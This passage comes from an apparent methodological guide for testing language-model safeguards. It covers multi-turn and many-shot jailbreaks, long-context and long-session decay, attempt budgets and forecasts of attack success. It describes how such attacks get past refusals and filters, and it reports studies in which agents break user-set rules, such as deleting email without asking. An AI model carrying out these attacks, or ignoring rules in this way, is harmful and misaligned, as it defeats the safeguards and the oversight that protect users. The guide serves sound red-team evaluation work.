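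Besides having several turns, the human attackers could send as many messages as they could type in half an hour, react to every reply, and use their experience of attacking other models. Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a one-to-one comparison with automated attacks. They report that 91.62% of the successful attacks on these requests took more than one turn, but these skilled attackers were free to continue, so the figure doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed with one prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that future work could restrict human attackers to a single turn, which would help to answer that question.

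### The same attacks in both formats

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of turn structure in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They took attacks that disguise a harmful request with a simple code and prepared each in two formats, as one prompt and as the same text divided over several messages. They wrote the messages beforehand, so the attacker couldn't adapt and skill didn't affect the results. They tried the attacks on eight models and labelled 382 cases by hand.

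On average, the single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%, so most of the large difference between formats had disappeared. The formats still differed in which attacks worked. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts. The pattern reversed with GPT-3.5, where a third of the successful attacks worked only as single prompts and none worked only as conversations.

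Gibbs and colleagues ran each attack only once in each format, and acknowledge that chance could have affected the size of these differences. The effect could be large. If an attack works half the time in either format, single runs in the two formats will give different results half the time, and two thirds of the attacks that succeed at all will seem to work in only one format. The samples are also small. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus fit counts of five and one out of twelve attacks, and six coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Running each attack twice in the same format would have shown how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

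Some of the conversations may have failed because the model lost track of the coded request. Among cases in which the model understood the request, 28.7% of single prompts and 36.1% of conversations succeeded. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that conversations may therefore become more dangerous as models improve. That is possible, but the filtered sets are less closely matched, since models did not always understand the same attacks in both formats.

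*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, shows more clearly how unstable the effect is. It reports the same two averages but also splits the results for five models by whether the attack requested its answer in code, Welsh or Tamil. Conversations succeeded less often than single prompts in 11 of the 15 combinations. When the attacks asked GPT-4 to answer in Welsh, single prompts succeeded 58% of the time and conversations 4%. With coded answers, conversations did slightly better, 48% against 42%. These differences are far too large to be noise, and they go in both directions.

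All these models are old, and the attacks were unusual. Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *DailySafe*, tested newer models, though on accidents rather than attacks. They wrote 195 everyday exchanges in which something earlier makes an innocent question risky, such as a question about preparing tomatoes on a chopping board that has held raw chicken. They gave 16 models each exchange turn by turn, then again with all the user's messages and images merged into one request. Merging lowered the share of exchanges that the models handled safely by an average of 1.2 percentage points. Individual changes ranged from a 10.8-point fall for MiMo-V2.6-Flash to a 6.5-point rise for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Ten of the 16 models changed by less than three points, which is about as much as some models varied between repeat runs.

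So two quite different experiments that kept the content the same found a small average effect and large differences between models. Neither let an attacker steer the conversation, which may be how conversations help attackers most. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. Its controlled experiments on representative multi-turn methods found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker developed the harmful request across turns than on matched increases in context length or number of queries. If this is right, persistence can't fully explain why multi-turn attacks succeed, and a test that only splits a prompt across turns will underestimate what a skilled attacker can do in conversation.

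Other comparisons are harder to interpret. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful goals. But a separate system generated the single prompts, so the result partly reflects which system writes better attacks. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) merged the conversations from the 2024 human study into single prompts, which often raised the success rate. But its main comparison set the best of three merged versions against one conversation.

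Filters can also respond differently to the two formats. Gibbs and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails, a system in which a language model screens what users send. With GPT-4 doing the screening, it missed 51.8% of attacks sent as single prompts and none sent as conversations, but it also blocked 96.1% of harmless conversations. Testers therefore need to include harmless conversations when they assess how well a filter handles conversations. With GPT-3.5, the filter missed more attacks when it screened the whole conversation (62.2% instead of 45.5%).

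### A matched design

A tester can isolate the effect of turns by varying turn structure and adaptation separately and keeping everything else the same, which takes four groups of attacks. In the example below, attackers in each group get up to 20 target calls for each of 200 harmful requests. The success rates are invented.

| | Messages written beforehand | Messages adapted to the replies |
|---|---|---|
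| **New chat for every message** | 20 single prompts: 8% | 20 single prompts, each revised after the last reply: 15% |
| **Several messages per chat** | Four conversations of five messages: 10% | Four conversations of five messages, each message revised after the last reply: 24% |

Reading down a column gives the effect of turns, which is 2 points when the messages are fixed and 9 when the attacker can adapt. Reading across a row gives the effect of adaptation, which is 7 points for single prompts and 14 for conversations. In this example, conversation mainly helps an attacker who adapts to the model's replies. A tester who instead compared adaptive conversations with one attempt at a single prompt, which might succeed 2% of the time, would attribute a 22-point increase to conversation.

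The comparison works only if the tester controls a few details:

- **Target calls.** Every group needs the same maximum. The tester can then compare ASR@B, the share of harmful requests on which at least one of the first B target calls succeeds. Later messages in a conversation carry the earlier ones with them and so use more tokens, which the tester should report.
- **Attackers.** The same people, or the same attacker model, should work in all four groups. Nobody should attack one request in two groups, because they would carry over what they had learned. The tester can assign requests to people at random, and can start an attacker model afresh each time.
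- **Separate chats.** Attackers in the single-prompt groups may read the model's last reply, but they mustn't paste the earlier exchange into the next prompt. Otherwise they would be rebuilding the conversation inside a single message.
- **Judging.** An attacker can assemble a harmful answer from several partial replies. If the judge reads whole conversations but scores single replies one at a time, the conversations will have an unfair advantage. The judge should read all the replies to a request together in every group.

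Each request counts as one observation, however many messages the attackers send. In the example, adaptive conversations succeeded on 48 requests and adaptive single prompts succeeded on 30. If both succeeded on the same 22 requests, only conversations succeeded on another 26 and only single prompts on another 8. The success rates differ by 9 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6, so conversation probably helped. With 50 requests and the same proportions, the margin would be about 11 points, and the tester couldn't tell whether conversation helped. The tester should also run part of each group twice to see how often the same attack gives a different result.

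### When an auditor needs both formats

Most audits don't need the matched design, which is for testing claims about causes, such as a developer's claim that a new filter has removed the extra risk from conversations. An auditor who only wants to know whether people can break a product doesn't have to separate the effect of turns from the effect of persistence, because real attackers can use both.

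To support a claim that attacks fail, the auditor should test both single prompts and conversations if users can send a second message that the model reads together with the first. Nearly every chatbot and most developer interfaces allow this. Testing only conversations is not enough because attacks sometimes work only as single prompts, as happened with GPT-4 in Welsh. An auditor comparing two models, or two versions of one model, also needs both formats, because the model that is safer against single prompts may not be safer in conversations.

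Testing in one format is enough when the product keeps no history between requests, like a tool that summarises one document at a time. It is also enough when the auditor has already refuted the claim, for instance by finding a universal jailbreak that fits in one prompt.

Conley and Chang propose a manual review for any model whose single-prompt and conversation rates differ by more than 15 points, which would flag eight of their 15 models. This is a reasonable way to prompt further questions, but the gap depends on which attacks the tester chose for each format. The rule also wouldn't flag Claude Opus 4.5, whose rate rose fivefold but by only 9 points. Even when a model's gap is small, later tests should still include both formats.

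If money is short, the auditor can let adaptive attackers start a new chat at any time and record the turn on which each attack succeeded. This covers some single-turn attacks at no extra cost. But attackers who can keep talking may not perfect their opening message, so the auditor should also run a fixed set of single prompts. The auditor should report the two success rates in separate columns, each with its number of target calls, because their average would not describe any attacker.

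## How long the test context should be

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, whether that text is a single prompt or a long conversation. Developers measure it in tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Safety tests have not kept up. The samples in *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark for long inputs, average 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens, so a product that accepts a million tokens could pass the test with less than 1% of its context window filled.

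"Long context" can mean three things in a safety test. An attacker may fill one prompt with examples of an assistant misbehaving, to get the model to continue the pattern. A harmful request may come with a mass of unrelated material, which could make the model less cautious or confuse it. Or the model may work as an agent, using tools over many steps, until its history is so long that it loses track of its original instructions. A model could resist every example an attacker can fit in a prompt and still forget, hours into a job, an instruction not to delete files.

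### Prompts filled with examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues put up to 256 examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests into a single prompt, followed by the request they wanted answered. They ran most of the experiments on Claude 2.0. With five examples, the attack never worked on requests involving violence, deception, discrimination or regulated goods, but with 256 it worked consistently. The success rate had not levelled off at about 70,000 tokens, the length of the longest prompts they tried on those requests. On a separate set of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4.

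The researchers also measured how probable the harmful answer was, which can reveal a trend before any attack succeeds. With *n* examples, the average negative log-probability followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = *Cn*^(−*α*) + *K*

A lower value means a harmful answer is more likely. *C* sets how hard the attack is at the start, *α* sets how quickly extra examples help, and *K* is the lowest value the curve can approach. Suppose, with invented values, that *C* is 10, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is zero. The probability of a harmful answer to a typical request is about 0.7% with four examples, 8% with 16, 29% with 64 and 54% with 256. A tester who stopped at four examples would rarely see a harmful answer. Outside evaluators can fit such a curve only if the developer shares output probabilities, which Charnock and colleagues put in their second access level.

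Ordinary safety training raised *C* but didn't reduce *α*, and training against this attack didn't reduce *α* either. In the invented example, doubling *C* would force the attacker to use four times as many examples for the same result. That may be enough for a product with a short context window, but with a long one the attacker can add more examples. In one case, adding warnings to the prompt before it reached the model worked better, cutting the success rate of attacks with 205 examples from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues left open how much the warnings would reduce the model's usefulness.

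*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law, but on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Comparable curves for today's frontier models are hard to find, and developers have had more than two years to respond to these findings, so a tester shouldn't assume either that the attack still works or that it has stopped working.

### Requests surrounded by unrelated material

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran a control that tested 15 models on 100 openly harmful requests placed inside contexts of different lengths. On average, 100% of responses were safe with no added context, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the drop at 64,000. Its rate fell from 100% to 72% and then 55%, while the other 14 models were all at 91% or above at 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 and the two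 Claude models stayed at 100% at every length. The judge counted a response as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful request, so a model that overlooked the request would also have scored as safe.

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested that possibility by giving agents harmful and harmless multi-step tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so much of the apparent gain in safety was probably a loss of ability. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or by about half according to the results section. Although fewer refusals make it look more dangerous, by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks.

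The type and position of the padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano performed best with unrelated fiction, worse with random tokens and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Both models' performance fell faster when the padding came after the task than before it. Two results reported "at 100,000 tokens" could therefore come from very different tests.

### Long agent sessions

The cleanest experiment on agents, *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), involves no attacker. It uses 103 scenarios in which a user gives an agent a task and a safety rule, such as asking before it deletes any email, and returns to the task later. The experiment varied the length of the harmless history in between and whether the user repeated the rule. With a short history, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of runs, with or without a reminder. With a long history, which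 was only about 6,000 tokens, it did so in 1.0% of runs with a reminder and 12.4% without one.

A user states these rules in the session, whereas most safeguards against misuse come from training or filters. The result is therefore most relevant to products whose safeguards include written instructions, such as those in many system prompts. Prohibitions may be especially likely to lose their effect. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models followed prohibitions less as a session went on but kept following instructions to do something. Its safety threshold for one model, Mistral Large 3, was about 15,000 tokens.

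Agent products often summarise their history to save space, and a summary can leave out the agent's rules. In *Governance Decay* (2026), violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of summarising, although a method that always kept the oldest turn preserved the rules. A test that feeds the model its full history would miss this.

Studies with an attacker also find more failures in longer sessions. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) attacked 13 tool-using models and counted the sessions that ended in a prohibited action. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share rose from 12% with one turn to 41% over the full session. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 2%. The sessions averaged 14.7 turns, which is short for an agent. Each extra turn also gave the attacker another try.

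Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested longer conversations, with 51 model responses in each. The share of safe responses fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% at the end. They describe the study as a proof of concept, and it covers three open-weight models and two harmful requests. They also continued each conversation after the first unsafe answer, so the late figures partly reflect models continuing unsafe behaviour they had already begun. *History Anchors* (2026) suggests that this matters a great deal, because one or two unsafe actions in an agent's history could be enough to steer the strongest models towards more, while a harmless history had no such effect.

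Developers acknowledge the problem but have published little data. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) conceded that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. Its follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in self-harm cases and 16% in cases of harm to others, but gave neither the starting rates nor the conversation lengths. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company's tests before internal deployment had missed failures in a long-running model, and recommended evaluations that match the length of real sessions.

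Few of these measurements come near the context limits of current products. The longest run in any of the studies was 800,000 tokens, on GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that was already old. Testers will mostly have to measure the effect of context length themselves.

### Running a length sweep

A length sweep repeats one test at several context lengths.

1. Choose widely spaced lengths up to the product's limit, for example 1,000, 8,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million tokens. The longest prompt has to leave room for the answer.
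2. Run the same harmful requests at every length, with the same number of attempts, model settings and judge.
3. If the attack relies on what fills the context, such as examples or a hostile history, run the requests again with harmless filler of equal length. The gap between the two runs at one length is the effect of the content. Any change in the harmless run from one length to the next is the effect of length.
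4. Give the model ordinary tasks at each length, about as difficult as the harmful ones and in the same position in the prompt.
5. Record refusals separately from failures, such as garbled answers or answers to some other question.

Testing ordinary tasks at each context length helps the tester tell whether attacks fail because of the safeguards or because the model is less capable at that length. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests at 8,000 tokens and 5% at a million, while the model completes 95% of ordinary tasks at the shorter length and 25% at the longer. From the attack rates alone, the tester would probably report that long contexts make the model four times safer. But dividing the attack success rate by the task completion rate gives about 20% at both lengths, so the safeguards may be no stronger at a million tokens. This is a rough correction because it assumes that longer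 contexts reduce performance equally on harmful and harmless tasks.

When testing an agent, testers should fill the context with a plausible working history and leave the product's own compaction on. Random text makes tests easy to reproduce, but it doesn't resemble anything a user would send.

### What the sweep costs

Long contexts are expensive because developers charge for every token the model reads. Hadeliya and colleagues stopped running harmless tasks on GPT-5 beyond 10,000 tokens, partly because of the cost. The table shows the cost at each length of trying 360 harmful requests ten times each, or 3,600 calls to the target model, assuming a price of $3 per million input tokens.

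| Context length | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.6 million | $11 |
| 8,000 | 29 million | $86 |
| 64,000 | 230 million | $691 |
| 256,000 | 922 million | $2,765 |
| 1 million | 3.6 billion | $10,800 |
| **Total** | **4.8 billion** | **about $14,400** |

The longest setting accounts for three quarters of the cost. A full run with harmless filler would double the total, but trying 100 ordinary tasks once at each length would add only about $400. These figures exclude the cost of output. Prices also differ between models. At the base price of $8 per million input tokens implied by Anthropic's charges for Claude Fable 5.2, the sweep would cost about $38,000.

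Caching can cut the bill sharply when many prompts open with the same text, because the developer stores that text and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, a tenth of the input price to reuse it. At those rates, a tester who used ten different fillers for all 3,600 calls at a million tokens would pay about $1,100 instead of $10,800, provided the calls came close together. For caching to work, the filler has to come before the request. With only ten fillers, a single unusual one would affect a tenth of the results.

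Live agent sessions cost far more because the model rereads its history at every step. In a session that grows to a million tokens in 100 equal steps, the model reads about 50 million tokens, which costs roughly $150 without caching. The tester can save money by recording a few long sessions and adding different harmful requests at the end of each. But then the attacker can't influence how the session develops, and that influence may be the main danger.

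Testers can also save money by using fewer requests at the longest setting. With 60 requests instead of 360, the million-token runs would cost $1,800 and the whole sweep about $5,400. If the attack succeeded on 10% of requests, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 3 percentage points to nearly 8. If it never succeeded, the tester could rule out a true rate above about 5%, instead of about 1%. Results for individual categories would be even less precise. If the 360 requests cover six kinds of misuse equally, the smaller sample has only ten of each, and if the attack failed on all ten, its true success rate could still be 26%.

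The tester should draw the 60 requests at random within each category before seeing any results, and compare lengths using only those 60. Making one attempt at each of the 360 requests would cost even less, $1,080, and would preserve coverage. But the tester could then compare only one-attempt success rates across lengths, and would learn little about an attacker who keeps trying at a million tokens.

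Even a small sample at the context limit is much better than none. If the tester stops at 64,000 tokens, any claim that attacks fail should cover only inputs up to that length, unless the developer is willing to cap the product's inputs there.

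## Setting the number of attempts and the cost

A tester also has to decide how many times to try each request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once may succeed on the fortieth try. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open-weight model, without a jailbreak. None succeeded when the model gave one response to each request, but when it gave 100, a language model acting as judge found at least one success for half of the requests, although some of the responses were incoherent. Chouldechova and colleagues had seen something similar with randomness set very high, but this test used the default setting of a popular program for running models.

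### The success curve

ASR@B counts a harmful request as broken if any of the first *B* calls to the target model succeeds. If a tester makes up to 50 calls on each of 200 requests and breaks 30 of the requests, ASR@50 is 15%, whether the successes came on the first call or the fiftieth. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts every separately generated response as a call, even when the interface returns several at once, because otherwise a tester could make ten attempts in one batch and count them as one call.

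ASR@B suits cases where an attacker needs only one good answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts it with a measure that counts a request only if all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 99.9% of the time, and all ten will succeed 0.1% of the time. The stricter measure helps judge an attack's reliability, but it would make a model's safeguards look far stronger than they are.

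Plotting ASR@B for every budget from one call upwards gives a success curve. The curve can't fall, because an extra call doesn't undo an earlier success. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, the tester stopped while more calls were still producing new successes. If it is level, the target may resist the remaining requests, or the attack may have run out of variations. He et al. tested some attacks that consist of a few fixed templates, with the target's randomness turned off. An attack with eight templates then has only eight different tries, so its curve is level after the eighth, whatever the target.

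A tester can make 100 attempts at each request and use the results to estimate the success rate for any smaller budget. If the attempts are interchangeable and *k* of them succeeded, the chance that a random *N* of them include at least one success is 1 − C(100 − *k*, *N*)/C(100, *N*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A request with three successes in 100 attempts therefore contributes 27% to ASR@10. The formula doesn't suit adaptive attacks, because their later attempts build on earlier ones. For those attacks, the tester has to keep the attempts in order and record when the first success came.

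The attempts must also differ from one another. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that part of their test had sent one fixed prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness turned off, so the 100 attempts were one attempt repeated. Every stored response looked normal. They now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses per request by the number of attempts. The result should be close to one, unless a filter keeps returning the same stock refusal. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) counts new prompts separately from repeated responses to the same prompt, which helps because a filter that blocks a prompt once will probably block it every time.

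### Three models with the same one-attempt rate

As noted earlier, *N* independent attempts with a chance *p* each produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Requests differ in how vulnerable they are, and ASR@N is the average of this quantity over all *K* requests:

ASR@N = (1/*K*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*N*]

Each attempt here is one target call, so *N* equals *B*. The table shows three hypothetical models that all have a 1% attack success rate on one attempt but differ in how the chance of success varies between requests.

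| Chances of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| Chances follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
| 1% of requests always succeed, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A Beta distribution describes quantities between zero and one. Its two parameters, *α* and *β*, set its shape, and its average is *α*/(*α* + *β*). With 0.1 and 9.9, about two thirds of requests have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, and about one in 40 has more than a 10% chance. Averaging over the distribution gives

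ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) Γ(*β* + *N*)] / [Γ(*β*) Γ(*α* + *β* + *N*)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For 100 attempts this comes to 22%.

The first and third models are the extremes. For a given one-attempt rate, ASR@N is highest when every request is equally vulnerable, because fewer successes are repeats on the same request. It is lowest when some requests always succeed and the rest never do. For a reader who knows only the one-attempt rate *r*, the success rate after *N* independent attempts could be anywhere from *r* to 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

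### Reading Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's public tracker gives the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models when attackers seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The table adds the range of chances after 100 attempts that is consistent with each figure.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 100 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
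| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 1.4–76% | 2.9% | 2.9–95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 2.3–90% | 3.3% | 3.3–97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 5.7–99.7% | 6.2% | 6.2–99.8% |

The one-attempt column is a fair way to compare the models against an attacker who makes one attempt. Astra is about four times as resistant as Neon to chemical attacks by that measure. But the ranges at 100 attempts overlap almost completely, so the ranking could change for a more persistent attacker.

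The true figures are probably well inside these ranges. In the competition described earlier, 1,179 people produced 157,308 breaks, an average of 133 each. Someone who finds a method that works can reuse it, so breaks come in clusters and the equal-chances extreme is unrealistic. However, the upper limits assume that each attempt is no better than the last, so a person who learns from refusals could exceed them. Gray Swan's benchmark also mixes single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so one "attempt" may include several target calls.

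Break rates from competitions also need careful interpretation. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A rate of 0.3% is about one break per 330 attempts, which a script can easily make but is a lot to type by hand.

### Forecasting success at larger budgets

Trying every request a thousand times is expensive, so testers would like to forecast ASR@1000 from a smaller run. The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula, can give too low a forecast, because a request that fails all 100 attempts has an observed rate of zero and is predicted never to succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% would fail 100 times in a row 61% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

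Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by fitting a Beta distribution to all the requests together. They make *n* attempts on each request, count the successes, and find the *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely. For large *N*, the share of requests that survive shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−*α*). Their most accurate forecast starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only *α*:

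ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, 78% of requests still haven't succeeded after 100 attempts. Multiplying that by (100/1,000)^0.1, or 0.79, gives a forecast of 62% after 1,000 attempts. The forecast success rate is therefore 38%, close to the exact 37%.

To test their method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for every combination of three attacks, two targets and two judges. They then drew 100 attempts per request at random and used them to forecast ASR@1000. Their method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the true ASR@1000 was 92.6%, while the Beta method gave 89.4% and the obvious method gave 77.2%.

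They also compared ways to divide a fixed number of attempts among requests. With about 800 attempts in total, making ten on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 2.98 points. Making five on each of 159 requests or 20 on each of 40 was slightly worse, with an average error of about 3.4 points. With ten times as many attempts, the division hardly mattered.

Running the forecast backwards gives what Feng and colleagues call Budget@τ, the number of attempts needed to succeed on a share *τ* of requests:

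Budget@τ ≈ *n* × [(1 − ASR@n)/(1 − *τ*)]^(1/*α*)

This is an attractive way to report a result because "about 500 attempts to break 95% of requests" is easy to compare with the number of attempts an attacker can make. Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict the budget for 95% success in three cases. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but none of the predictions extrapolated beyond two and a half times the measured budget.

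Longer forecasts can be very sensitive to *α*. In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, the formula predicts that an attacker would need about 8,800 attempts to succeed on half the requests. A tester who had estimated *α* as 0.12 would have predicted about 4,200. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a smaller *α* means a smaller budget, but their formula implies the opposite when ASR@n is the same.)

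The method also assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. The fitted values apply to only one combination of attack, target, judge and set of requests, so a tester who changes any of these has to fit them again. A Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. They didn't test frontier models. Their remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, and an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

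A plain Beta distribution also implies that every request will succeed eventually. Feng and colleagues suggest allowing for a share of requests, *π*, that never succeed, so that the curve levels off at 1 − *π*. But it is hard to tell a request that can never succeed from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, because the second will usually fail 100 times out of 100 too.

Zhang and colleagues had difficulty with this kind of data in July 2026. They had made 100 attempts on each of 100 requests against three small open-weight models with an added defence, and many requests had never succeeded. They fitted a Beta distribution plus a share of requests with no chance of success.

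| Target | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.0% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

All three forecasts for 1,000 attempts are impossible because they are lower than what the researchers had already measured at 100. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to a two-peaked distribution, in which some requests succeed on nearly every attempt and a long tail rarely succeeds. They drew no conclusion about larger budgets.

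This is evidence against their variant more than against the original, because they estimated the parameters differently. Feng and colleagues' preferred forecast also starts from the measured rate, so it is always accurate at that point. But its slope still depends on the fitted *α*, so a poor fit could make later predictions wrong. Some of the gap for Gemma may also be noise. When Zhang and colleagues repeated that test with a new random seed on different hardware, ASR@100 was 8% instead of 15%.

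To check for this problem, a tester can fit the distribution to the first half of the attempts already made and use it to forecast the second half. If the forecast doesn't match the second half, it shouldn't appear in a safety claim.

### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

Published attack success rates come from very different budgets. A study by He and colleagues re-tested 11 published attacks, allowing each up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Three of the attacks use fixed templates, one makes random variations of a prompt, and seven use an attacker model to write or revise prompts. The targets were four open-weight models and GPT-4o.

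On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the attacks that use an attacker model succeeded on 60.5% of requests at five calls, compared with 43.5% for the random-variation attack. At 100 calls, the random-variation attack was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%. With 200 requests, the first gap is much too large to be chance. The second is about as large as its margin of error if the two results are treated as independent samples, so it is safer to conclude that the early lead disappeared than that the order reversed.

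Which attack worked better also depended on the target model. On GPT-4o, the attack that used an attacker model had a success rate of 85.0% at 100 calls, compared with 54.5% for the other attack. An evaluator who used only the attack that did best on Llama would have underestimated how vulnerable GPT-4o is.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger reversal. On Vicuna 7B, another old model, one attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 when they allowed each up to five responses. They also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack ran, so the swing isn't due to the response limit alone. Feng and colleagues saw one attack overtake another at only 15 attempts.

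These results are a good reason to run at least two different kinds of attack and publish the curve for each. Otherwise, a developer or a rival could choose the budget at which its own model looks best.

### Calls, computing, money and hours

Calls to the target model are the easiest unit to count. Every attack on a closed model has to make them, and each one gives the developer another chance to detect the attacker. He et al. prefer target calls for these reasons, but record calls to the attacker model separately. One attack they tested averaged a 98.7% success rate with only 3.9 target calls per request, but it called its attacker model many times before each attempt, so target calls alone would greatly understate the resources it used.

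Total computing measures all the work in an attack on one scale. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps, for the target, the attacker model, the judge and any optimisation. One pass through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The paper plots success against total computing and reports the average amount an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate.

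Counting the operations an attack needs can distinguish between attacks with similar success rates. On one model with three billion parameters, two attacks reached success rates of 97% and 98% within ten steps, but the first needed 33.9 trillion operations to reach 50% and the second needed 13.4 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that the computation needed could differ by a factor of about five between categories of harm on the same model.

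Compute is less suitable for comparing targets of different sizes. A template attack needed 8.2 trillion operations against the version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and 22.8 trillion against the version with seven billion. Part of that rise comes from the larger model using more compute to write each response, which has nothing to do with its safeguards. He and colleagues also point out that outsiders generally can't obtain compute figures for closed models.

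*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Menon and Cheng, 2026) combines success and cost in one score. An immediate success counts as 1, and later successes lose up to 0.2, depending on the square of the share of the budget used. Menon and Cheng chose this maximum themselves, so a different tester could get a different ranking from the same data. For one attack, the discounted rates on three models were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48.0%, exactly four fifths of the plain rates of 17%, 31% and 60%, so every success had received the maximum penalty. The attack always ran its full 20 rounds in their experiments, so the penalty seems to reflect how they ran it rather than how hard the models were to break. A success curve contains the same information and doesn't require the tester to choose a penalty.

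**Money** is closest to what limits a real attacker, and readers outside the field understand it easily. This makes FAR.AI's dollar estimates, discussed in a later section, useful. But prices change, and Ehghaghi and colleagues note that the dollar cost of computing depends on the hardware or the contract. Payments to people are even harder to interpret. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes for 8.5 million conversations, or at least 12 cents each. That rate is too low to hire skilled attackers, and was possible presumably because most participants worked for a small chance of winning.

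Expert hours include time spent thinking between calls to the model, which no other unit measures directly. A specialist may spend a day reading about a filter and then get past it in three messages. But one person may do in an hour what takes another a month, so a result reported in hours needs a description of who did the work.

A tester can combine these units by finding which one the attacker would run out of first. The table does this for the three illustrative attackers from the section on claims and access, assuming two cents per target call, one typed message a minute, and one account ban for every 200 attack messages. The funded team has 300 accounts.

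| Most target calls allowed by | Novice | Skilled individual | Funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 5,000 | 250,000 | 25 million |
| Time, typing by hand | 960 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Accounts | 200–400 | 2,000 | 60,000 |

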